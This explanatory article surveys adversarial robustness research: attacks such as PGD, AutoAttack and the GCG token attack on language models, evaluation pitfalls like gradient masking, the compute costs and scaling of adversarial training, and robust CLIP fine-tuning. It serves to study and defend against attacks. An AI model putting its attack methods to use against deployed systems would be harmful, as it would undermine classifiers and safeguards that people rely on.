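# Combining pre-trained models without retraining, compared with training for adversarial robustness

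## Adversarial attacks and the two ways to resist them

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its input to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An ordinary classifier may label more than 90% of pictures correctly, yet get all of them wrong once an attacker changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Defenders can either change how a model learns or combine existing models without retraining them.

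For every picture, a classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, and the model predicts the first class. Multiplying all three logits by ten leaves the prediction the same but raises the first probability above 99.99%. A model's confidence can therefore change greatly without changing its predictions, which causes problems for people trying to test it.

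An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Researchers call the limit on this change the perturbation budget. CIFAR-10 is a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attacker raise or lower each number by up to 8, about 3% of the full range.

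*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses the same 8/255 budget for CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and fall into 1,000 classes. Researchers chose these budgets so that no allowed change should alter the right answer. If an attacker could repaint a cat as a dog, "dog" would be correct. The 8/255 budget caps the largest change to any single value, called the ℓ∞ norm. Some tests instead cap the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8 steps gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, well above that budget, so scores under the two norms are not comparable.

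The budget is one part of the threat model, which defines what the attacker may change, how much they may change it, and what they know about the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows everything, including the network's weights. In a black-box setting, the attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. Small pixel changes are only a small part of what a real attacker might try. Croce and colleagues regard resistance to them as necessary for safe deployment, but warn that a good score against them does not guarantee it.

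### How an attack searches within the budget

A white-box attacker can use the same technique that trains networks. Training relies on a loss, which is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability, and on the gradient of that loss, which shows how a small change in each weight would raise or lower it. The attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels. For each of the 3,072 pixel values, the sign of the gradient shows whether a small increase or decrease would raise the loss.

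The simplest attack changes the image in one step. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that increased the network's error. The change was imperceptible, but it altered how GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, classified an ImageNet picture. Another network misclassified 89.4% of the examples made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

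One step is crude, because the gradient describes the slope only in the immediate neighbourhood of the current picture. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one update:

x ← clip( x + η · sign(gradient of the loss at x) )

Here x is the current picture and η is the step size. The clipping is the "projection". If a step carries the value that began at 100 up to 110, the attack pulls it back to 108. It then computes the gradient at the new picture and steps again, typically a hundred times or more. Researchers usually credit the attack to Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They restarted the search from different random points and found that the runs often ended at solutions of similar quality, which suggested that PGD was getting close to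 the most damaging change the budget allowed. This held for the networks they studied but does not hold for every network.

### Measuring robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a specified attack. An input that the model already gets wrong counts as a failure on both, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

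A model's accuracy under a stated attack depends heavily on the attack. Ideally one would check every permitted alteration of every test picture, but Croce and colleagues point out that this is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. It proves that the model fails on the pictures where the attack succeeds, but the model may not be robust on the rest, because the attack may have been poor. A badly tuned attack makes any model look good, and for years authors tuned the attacks used to test their own defences.

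Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a fixed test of robustness called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks that need no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. The third looks for the smallest alteration that changes the prediction, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that tries random changes without using gradients. If any of the four fools the model on a picture, that picture counts as an error. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in 8. They offered the test as a minimum for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

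AutoAttack is the standard test behind RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up. By July 2026, the leaderboard listed 186 robust models on four tracks: CIFAR-10 under each of the two norms, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). Its maintainers accept only models that have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and don't run an optimisation procedure while classifying. In their experience, defences that break these rules mostly make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust.

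### Defences that only look robust

Gradient masking occurs when a defence hides the gradients that attacks follow, so the model looks robust but isn't. It can happen by accident. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model with logits so large that the probability of the correct class was almost exactly one. The loss was then almost zero, and the computer rounded the gradient to zero for nearly every pixel, which left PGD with almost nothing to follow. Their improved PGD with the usual loss lowered the model's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%. The full AutoAttack, which includes a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, lowered it to 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made ordinary PGD's estimate of robustness much more accurate.

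Other defences mask gradients by design. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attackers but offered no proof. Seven relied on masking. Some put an operation with no usable gradient in front of the classifier, others added randomness, and others chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or blew up. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly. When a defence used an operation with no gradient, for instance, they ran it as normal but computed the gradient using a similar, smooth function in its place.

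They also listed signs that a gradient attack on a defence has probably got stuck. A black-box attack may beat a white-box one, even though the white-box attacker knows strictly more. One big step may work at least as well as many small ones, or an attack with an unlimited budget may sometimes fail.

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence under test. One defence shows how much measured robustness can depend on the attack used. It replaced a standard component of the network with one that keeps only the largest signals in each layer, so the output changes abruptly under tiny changes to the input and the gradient becomes unreliable for attacks. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, with much of the drop coming from its black-box part, and Croce and colleagues then got 7.40%, mainly by running that part 30 times instead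 of once. They have since added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever the black-box part lowers the score by more than 0.2 points.

Authors who test their own defences adaptively do not always do it well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although almost all had come with an adaptive evaluation. The original authors had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out what attack the new defence required. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, which limits what any fixed test can establish.

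RobustBench lists the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found for a model next to its AutoAttack score. The difference can change the ranking. MeanSparse, an operator inserted into a network after training, gave a CIFAR-10 model 75.28% under AutoAttack, the highest score on that track. A stronger attack cut this to 73.10%, and the model now ranks second behind one with 73.71%. Any method that adds a component to a trained model should also be tested with stronger attacks, because the standard ones were not designed with the addition in mind.

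### Testing and proof

All the scores so far measure empirical robustness, which means they count pictures on which every attempted attack failed. Certified robustness is stronger because it requires a proof that covers every possible attack within a given radius of the input, including attacks not yet invented. Testing gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and certification gives a lower bound.

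The provable lower bound on a network's robust accuracy can be close to the upper bound measured by attacks. One small network on the RobustBench CIFAR-10 list has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy on that test set lies within that 0.4-point range. However, its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, compared with about 95% for a standard classifier.

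Certificates for larger networks tend to cover small radii. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) certified 49% of ImageNet test pictures against any change with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5. Its method takes the most common answer over many randomly sampled noisy copies of the input, so the guarantee holds with very high probability rather than complete certainty. A change of size 0.5 can noticeably alter a few pixels. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it shifts each value by about a third of one brightness step, while ImageNet's ℓ∞ budget allows 4 steps. These small radii are much of the reason the leaderboards, and most of the work on combining models, rely on attacks.

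### The trade-off and the two routes

Robust models usually classify ordinary pictures less accurately than standard models do, which researchers call the accuracy-robustness trade-off. A pair of CIFAR-100 models in *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows this trade-off.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-152 | 91.38% | 0.00% |
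| Robust WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.67% |

Out of 10,000 test pictures, the robust model gets about 1,600 more wrong than the standard model when nobody is attacking. Under attack, it still gets about 4,300 right, while the standard model gets none. Robust training does not account for the whole 16-point gap in clean accuracy, because the two networks have different architectures and the standard one was pre-trained on a large additional dataset. But Bunzel found that robust models average lower clean accuracy than standard models on all four RobustBench tracks, including in comparisons that match the architecture. The WideResNet is also a strong example of a robust model, and still ranked first on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list in April 2026.

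This is a poor trade-off for a service that attackers rarely target, because users would notice the extra errors every day but might never notice the robustness. Bai and colleagues give this as one reason companies seldom deploy robust models.

The first way to improve the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is to change training. The main method is adversarial training, in which the model learns from new adversarial examples generated against it throughout training. Researchers have refined it with better losses, larger networks and more data. The second way starts from finished models. The ResNet in the table is more accurate and the WideResNet is at least somewhat robust, so one might run both on each picture and blend their probabilities. Other methods take a vote across several models, average the weights of networks that share an architecture, or place a denoiser, a network that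 removes noise from pictures, in front of an ordinary classifier.

Papers often call such methods "training-free" because combining the models doesn't involve learning any new network weights. The term doesn't cover the training of the models themselves. The WideResNet was trained on 50 million synthetic images from a generative model in addition to the CIFAR-100 training set, and a blend that draws its robustness from the WideResNet depends on that earlier work. Bai and colleagues could choose their robust models from RobustBench because other groups had already trained and published them for the same three datasets. For a task where no such model exists, anyone who wants to mix in a robust classifier has to train it first.

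## What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training attacks the current network before every update to its weights, so each update takes several times as much computation. Robust networks also need far more training images than standard ones, and the extra images add more computation than the attacks do.

### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training pictures as low as possible. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the average loss low when an attacker has altered every picture in the worst permitted way:

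min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct class, f_θ is the network with weights θ, and L is the loss. δ is the change to the picture, which must stay within the perturbation budget. In the inner maximum, the attacker chooses the most damaging δ for each picture. The outer minimum is the defender's choice of a single set of weights that has to withstand all of those changes.

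Finding the exact inner maximum is intractable, so training approximates it with a short run of PGD. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, use a typical recipe for CIFAR-10. One training step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of 128 pictures with their labels.
2. Attack each picture with ten steps of PGD from a random start, using a step size of 2/255.
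3. Compute the loss on the altered pictures, take its gradient with respect to the weights, and move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

Ten steps of 2/255 could change a pixel value by 20/255, so the attack can reach the 8/255 limit and still change direction. Step 3 of training changes the network's weights, so the altered pictures may no longer fool it and new ones have to be made. Wu and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, so they had to attack every picture 200 times.

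### Counting the passes

A forward pass runs pictures through the network to get its outputs, and a backward pass works back from the loss to get the gradients. An ordinary training step takes one of each. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a training step with a T-step attack takes T + 1 pairs, and Wu and colleagues accordingly count 11 for a ten-step attack. However, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts a ten-step iteration at 9 times the normal compute.

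Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Wu and colleagues count every pass equally, while Bartoldson and colleagues count arithmetic operations, using one forward pass as the unit. An ordinary backward pass takes about two units because it computes how the loss depends on each layer's input and on its weights. The weights stay fixed during the attack, so the second calculation is unnecessary and a backward pass takes only about one unit.

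Their recipe also uses a loss called TRADES, which requires more computation. TRADES adds the error on the clean pictures to a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions, so every update has to process both versions.

| Part of one training step | Ordinary training | Ten-step attack with TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass on clean pictures, for the attack | none | 1 |
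| Ten attack steps, forward | none | 10 |
| Ten attack steps, backward | none | 10 |
| Weight update, forward | 1 | 2 |
| Weight update, backward | 2 | 4 |
| Total, in forward passes | 3 | 27 |

The factor of 9 is 27 divided by 3. With the simpler loss in Wu and colleagues' count, the same calculation gives 20 units for the attack and 3 for the update, a little under 8 times the computation of ordinary training.

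Adversarial training can take less time than operation counts suggest. In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) timed a ResNet-50 on one GPU at 19.25 seconds for an ordinary epoch and 123.85 seconds for an epoch with a 20-step attack. The second is 6.4 times as long, while counting operations would suggest about 14 times. Fixed overheads such as loading images probably explain part of the gap.

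Adversarial training takes a long time even on small images. Wu and colleagues took 575 seconds per epoch to train a WideResNet-34-10 adversarially on CIFAR-10 with one professional graphics card, or about 32 hours for 200 epochs. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, the same network took about four days for 80 epochs.

### Why robustness needs more data

CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures are enough for a standard classifier to reach about 95% clean accuracy, but too few for a robust one. When Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 adversarially, its robust accuracy on test pictures peaked at 48.81% and then fell to 43.19% by the end of training. Clean accuracy rose slightly over the same period, from 82.52% to 83.77%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell from 24.95% to 19.66%.

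In robust overfitting, the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on pictures it has trained on but gets worse on new ones. Stopping training early preserves the peak robustness on new pictures but does not raise it. Wu and colleagues reduced the drop from the peak on CIFAR-10 from 5.62 to 3.20 points by replacing all-or-nothing labels with softer ones, which give some probability to similar classes. This also raised the peak, but only to 50.38%.

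Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that learning to resist attacks can take many more examples than learning to classify ordinary inputs. The intuition is that a robust classifier has to correctly label every permitted alteration of a picture as well as the picture itself. Each picture has 3,072 values that can change, so the alterations cover a large region around it, and the classifier has to be right throughout that region even for pictures it has never seen.

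Researchers first collected extra real pictures. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding 500,000 machine-labelled photographs eliminated robust overfitting on CIFAR-10. But suitable photographs run out, so researchers used diffusion models to make more pictures. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from pictures. It makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

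Adding one million synthetic pictures raised Wu and colleagues' best CIFAR-100 result with a WideResNet only from 31.60% to 32.19%. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used up to 50 million and reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues then generated 300 million distinct pictures and trained their best model on 500 million in total, repeating some. Training for 200 epochs on the original training set uses 10 million pictures, counting repeats, so the extra data multiplied the training compute by 50, on top of the factor of 9 for the attacks.

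Bartoldson and colleagues usually trained with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones, but a network trained adversarially on only synthetic images still reached 71.7%.

### How far scale can go

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether CIFAR-10 robustness remains unsolved only because nobody has used enough computation. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They also varied the image quality, for a total of 238 training runs.

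The study measured picture quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID). A separate network converts real and generated pictures into lists of features, and FID measures how far the two sets differ in their averages and spread. Lower scores are better, and zero means no measured difference. Scores ranged from 1.65 for the best pictures to 35.54 for the worst, which came from a diffusion model that took only five denoising steps.

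The researchers then fitted a formula for the network's loss on the test set:

loss = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. E′ is the loss that remains however large both become. The fitted constants are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23, and picture quality determines the other two:

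E′ = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

B′ = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28

Worse pictures raise the floor, E′. They also lower B′, which leaves less to gain from adding more of them.

Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many pictures. Training computation grows with the product of parameters and pictures, so halving both terms takes more than 360 times the computation.

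Bartoldson and colleagues also used the formula to find a better way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and data. With good pictures, the network and the dataset should grow at roughly the same rate. The previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, had been too large for its data. Using the same amount of computation, they trained a network with 79 million parameters that reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about a point higher. They also estimated that a network half the ideal size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss, which is worthwhile if the network will be run many times.

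Their best model has 366 million parameters and took more than 10^21 operations to train. Its clean accuracy is 93.68%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 73.71%, still the highest on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list.

A straight line fitted to the study's training runs converts loss into accuracy: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. An infinitely large network trained on unlimited images from a perfect generator would have a loss of 0.48 and an accuracy of 90%. With the best real generator in the study, the ceiling is about 84%. Both figures are for accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to be about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack.

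Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take roughly 10^30 operations, even with unlimited perfect training images. That is about 3,000 years of computation on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024, and several hundred million times the computation used to train their best model.

These numbers are extrapolated very far from results on one family of networks and one small dataset. A more flexible version of the formula puts the floor at 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would lower the 90% ceiling to about 87%. A better training method could also change the curve, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for one. But robustness improves slowly with computation in all three of their fits to the data, so scaling up the current method looks like a poor plan.

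### Attacked pictures that no longer fit their labels

If the 8/255 budget is too small to change what a picture shows, people should score close to 100%, so a ceiling of 90% is strange. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 pictures, out of 10,000, that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team classified the attacked versions and then the originals, and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions.

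The three people got about 64% of the attacked pictures right on average, 25 points lower than on the originals. If they and GPT-4 classified the other 7,371 pictures perfectly, accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46% for the people and 85.31% for GPT-4.

The researchers counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. The other 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The attack had in effect turned the original object into a convincing bird or dog. The rest of the invalid pictures showed no clear object of any class.

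So the usual budget sometimes lets an attacker change the right answer, though this seems to happen mostly in attacks on robust networks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work which found that people are easier to trick with pictures built to attack a robustly trained network. A plausible reason is that such a network relies more on features people also use, so an attacker has to alter those features to fool it.

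Leaving out the 727 invalid pictures raises the model's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The leaderboard therefore somewhat understates the robust accuracy of the top models, although the model still trails humans by 17 points. The close match between the predicted 90% ceiling and the human 90.46% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the panel was three colleagues who knew the dataset and every picture came from an attack on one model. Attacks on a better model would produce different pictures.

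The same problem can affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looked like a dog, or something between the two, after the ten-step training attack, but the network still has to learn to label it a horse.

### Attempts to cut the cost

Most of the computation in each update goes into the attack, so researchers have tried to make the attack faster. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports that seven-step training of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 took about four days on one graphics processor. Its method uses the backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights to compute the gradient for the pixels as well, with almost no extra computation. It then updates the weights and the picture together.

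This gives only one attack step per update, which is too weak. The method therefore trains on each batch m times in a row, so the changes to each picture build up, and divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total computation constant. With m = 8, each picture gets eight attack steps per epoch, but the network goes through the dataset only an eighth as often. The weights also change after every step, so no picture faces a full attack on a fixed network.

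Another approach is to keep a separate attack but limit it to a single step. By Bartoldson and colleagues' accounting, with the simpler loss, this takes about 1.7 times as much computation as ordinary training. In early attempts, according to *Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes* (2021), networks trained on one-step attacks became more robust to those attacks but not to attacks that take many steps. Gradient masking probably explains this, since a misleading gradient at the original picture is enough to defeat a single step.

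Single-step adversarial training works much better from a random starting point. *Reducing Adversarial Training Cost with Gradient Approximation* (2023) describes this version as equal to multi-step training, with much less computation. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) tested both kinds of network with a 20-step attack, restarted ten times, over a range of ℓ2 budgets. The single-step networks did better than the seven-step networks against small changes but worse against large ones.

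Wang and colleagues kept the attack unchanged but replaced the first 10 to 30 of 100 adversarial training epochs with ordinary training, which cut the total time by 8% to 25%. In one CIFAR-10 comparison with 20 ordinary epochs, clean accuracy rose from 70.16% to 72.97% while robust accuracy barely changed, from 36.23% to 36.21%. Replacing half the epochs lowered both. These baselines are weak, since Wu and colleagues reached 48.81% robust accuracy with a ResNet-18 on the same dataset using standard adversarial training, so the saving may not hold for stronger training setups.

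Using less compute for the attack also doesn't reduce the compute needed for the rest of training. Even if the attack had required no compute, Bartoldson and colleagues' best run would still have needed more than 10^20 operations, because of the size of the network and the 500 million images.

### Language models

Adversarial training works differently for text because an attacker cannot change a word by 3%. The usual attacks instead add or replace tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) mainly used an attack called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It appends ten tokens to the text, then in each round uses gradients to find promising replacements, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. They tried 128 replacements per round, so 64 rounds on a single text can require more than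 8,000 forward passes.

Attacking every training example this way would take too much computation to be practical. Howe and colleagues started with language models they had already fine-tuned to classify text, for instance as spam or not spam. In each round, they attacked 200 examples, added the attacked versions to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Accuracy on clean text generally held steady or improved.

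In experiments on Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more computation overall, because each round takes more in a larger model.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measures how much computation adversarial training needs to reduce GCG's success rate on the spam task to 10% without losing more than two points of clean accuracy. It reanalyses Howe and colleagues' public data on eight sizes of Pythia model, up to 2.6 billion parameters. Canale registered the method and the decision rule before examining any outcome.

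The computation for adversarial training grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. The number of training examples fell as N^−0.42. A model ten times as large therefore needed about 60% fewer examples but about four times as much computation. Pre-training computation grew faster, in direct proportion to N for these models, so adversarial training fell from about 0.3% of pre-training computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

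Those shares are much smaller than the ninefold computation for images, but the tasks are very different. The language models started from pre-trained networks, chose between two classes, and had to withstand ten tokens added to the end of a text. When Howe and colleagues moved the added tokens to the beginning, the robustness did not reliably carry over at any model size. At every size they studied, attackers gained more than defenders when both doubled their computation. This advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually gain more.

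Canale's exponent is also less certain than its interval suggests. Howe and colleagues trained smaller models for more rounds, with attacks that strengthened more slowly. This probably inflated the smaller models' compute and made its growth with model size look slower than it is. The four smallest models were all trained the same way, but the estimate from them ranges from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to determine the exponent.

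The training attack mattered more than the size of the model. Howe and colleagues also trained some models against an attack that tries random tokens and takes much less compute. In Canale's analysis, none of these models, at any size, met the 10% target against GCG, which succeeded 15% to 35% of the time even in the best results.

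## Why robust training is hard to join to large pre-trained models

Besides cost, compatibility is the other main argument for combining finished models. Bai and colleagues open the MixedNUTS paper by arguing that nobody knows how well different robust training schemes work together, and that such schemes are hard to apply to large models, which are often trained on tasks other than classification. An earlier paper from the same group, *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), went further and said that robust training may conflict with techniques needed for the best clean or robust accuracy. Neither paper tests this. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) also say in *Diversifying Counterattacks* that fine-tuning a pre-trained model can weaken its ability to generalise, but they rely on earlier work for this claim.

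### How much clean accuracy robust models lose

Bunzel measured the accuracy gap by comparing the clean accuracy of all 186 robust models on RobustBench with that of several standard models. The table gives the robust models' average shortfall in percentage points.

| Track | Robust models | Behind the best standard model | Behind a matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
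| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

The accuracy gap between the robust models and the best standard model is only partly due to robust training. It also reflects pre-training, which most of the robust models never had. On ImageNet, the best standard model is CoCa, which learned from images paired with text and reaches 91.00%. Bunzel also made a list meant to exclude models with extra training data, but its best entry has the same 91.00%.

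Comparing networks with the same architecture is fairer, but the standard accuracy of many of these networks has never been published. For 94 of the 184 matched models, Bunzel had to substitute a related network. For instance, WideResNet-70-16 is compared with WideResNet-40-8. Among exact matches alone, the average gaps range from 4.0 to 14.0 points. The ImageNet figure is probably too low, because the standard accuracies from the torchvision library are for models trained with its original recipes, not its improved ones.

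Two robust models beat their matched baselines, by 0.40 and 0.39 points, though the first model's baseline was a substitute. Some of the other good results come from mixed classifiers. On the main CIFAR-10 track, MixedNUTS has the smallest gap to the best standard model, at 4.27 points. On CIFAR-100, the smallest gap is 10.87 points. This corresponds to a clean accuracy of 85.21%, the same figure Bai, Anderson and colleagues report for their mixed classifier.

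The gap has also been shrinking. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.56% clean accuracy, and those from 2024 averaged 77.35%. The best standard model improved only from 87.54% to 91.00% over the same period.

None of this shows that robust training conflicts with large-scale pre-training. By Bunzel's count, 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models used no extra training data, so the leaderboard contains almost no attempts to combine the two.

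### TRADES and its loss weight

TRADES, the two-part loss introduced in the last section, is the best-known attempt to control the trade-off during training. For each picture, the loss is:

L( f_θ(x), y ) + β · max over δ of D( f_θ(x + δ), f_θ(x) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. The second is the penalty for inconsistent outputs, with D measuring the difference. The penalty ignores the correct label, so it is zero when a network gives the same wrong answer to both versions. The ordinary loss pushes the network towards the right answer.

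The loss weight β sets how much the penalty counts. Suppose a picture has a clean loss of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.5. With β = 6, the total loss is 3.1, almost all of it from the penalty, so training mostly makes the outputs more stable. With β = 0.1, the total is 0.15, and two thirds of it comes from the clean loss. Setting β to zero gives standard training.

β matters only during training, when it determines which weights give the lowest loss. The finished network contains no β that its owner could turn up or down, so a different balance requires different weights and therefore another training run. The original TRADES paper settled on β = 6 for the most robust model. To trace the curve between that and standard training, Bai, Anderson and colleagues had to train three more WideResNet-34-10 networks, with β at 0, 0.1 and 0.3. At the 32 hours that adversarial training of this architecture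 took in the timings given earlier, trying five robust settings would occupy a graphics card for almost a week.

Some alternatives, such as instance adaptive adversarial training (IAAT), produce a single balance between accuracy and robustness, with no explicit way to choose another. IAAT gives each training image its own attack budget. In tests by Bai, Anderson and colleagues, it reached a clean accuracy of 89.19%, compared with 84.92% for the TRADES model with β = 6.

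### Whether training methods combine with each other

TRADES combines well with extra data. The CIFAR-10 results that Bai, Anderson and colleagues collected from earlier papers show this:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 85.29% | 57.20% |
| TRADES with extra unlabelled photographs | 91.10% | 65.88% |
| TRADES with images from a newer diffusion model | 93.25% | 70.69% |

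The networks may differ in architecture, so the data may not explain all of the improvement. Still, both kinds of accuracy rose, and the CIFAR-10 record described in the last section also came from combining TRADES, synthetic images and a large network. The general claim that training methods are hard to combine is too pessimistic here.

Other combinations have failed. One group added a component based on differential equations to a TRADES model and reported 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack flagged the result as potentially unreliable, and an adaptive attack reduced the accuracy to 64.20%. TRADES trained with unlabelled photographs scores higher than that without the component.

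Enlarging the network doesn't always help either. Bai and colleagues trained a larger TRADES model on CIFAR-10 with all other settings unchanged, and neither its clean nor its robust accuracy improved. They suspect that the training schedule no longer suited the network. That would fit the scaling results from the last section, where larger networks did better when the data grew too. Fixing this seems to require new settings, and finding them can take a lot of compute because each attempt is another adversarial training run.

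It is less clear whether losses designed to ease the trade-off still help once training includes millions of synthetic images. A fair test would use the same images and network and change only the loss, but neither of the two papers that make the compatibility argument does this. Across papers, plain TRADES with synthetic images beats IAAT's clean accuracy by about four points, so the data seems to matter more than the refinement. The two gains may overlap rather than add up, because several refinements and extra data both reduce robust overfitting. The small gain from adding synthetic images to softer labels, described in the last section, fits that explanation.

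Synthetic images have been harder to use for adversarial training on ImageNet. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* that earlier attempts brought limited improvements. In their own experiments, the training loss oscillated and the network overfitted to the attacks, so they had to develop ways to reduce these problems.

### What adversarial fine-tuning does to CLIP

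CLIP is the standard example of a large model trained for something other than classification. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and phrases into lists of numbers called embeddings. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned pictures, so that a picture's embedding points in nearly the same direction as that of a matching phrase. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "A photo of a dog", one for each class, and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no training on those classes.

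Other systems depend on the same embeddings. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which answer questions about pictures, each connect CLIP's image encoder to a language model. Their developers kept the encoder fixed and trained other parts of the system to work with its embeddings. If someone later changes the encoder, those parts receive embeddings they weren't trained to handle.

TeCoA, the first method for making CLIP robust, attacks ImageNet pictures with PGD and trains the image encoder to match each attacked picture to the phrase for its correct class. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two problems with this training. It uses only the phrases for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so it can distort how the encoder represents everything else. It also measures similarity by the angle between embeddings, regardless of their length. The embeddings (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same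 way, so they give the same loss, but a language model that takes the raw numbers as input gets values twice as large from the second.

Schlarmann and colleagues proposed a different loss, called FARE:

max over δ of ‖ φ(x + δ) − φ_original(x) ‖²

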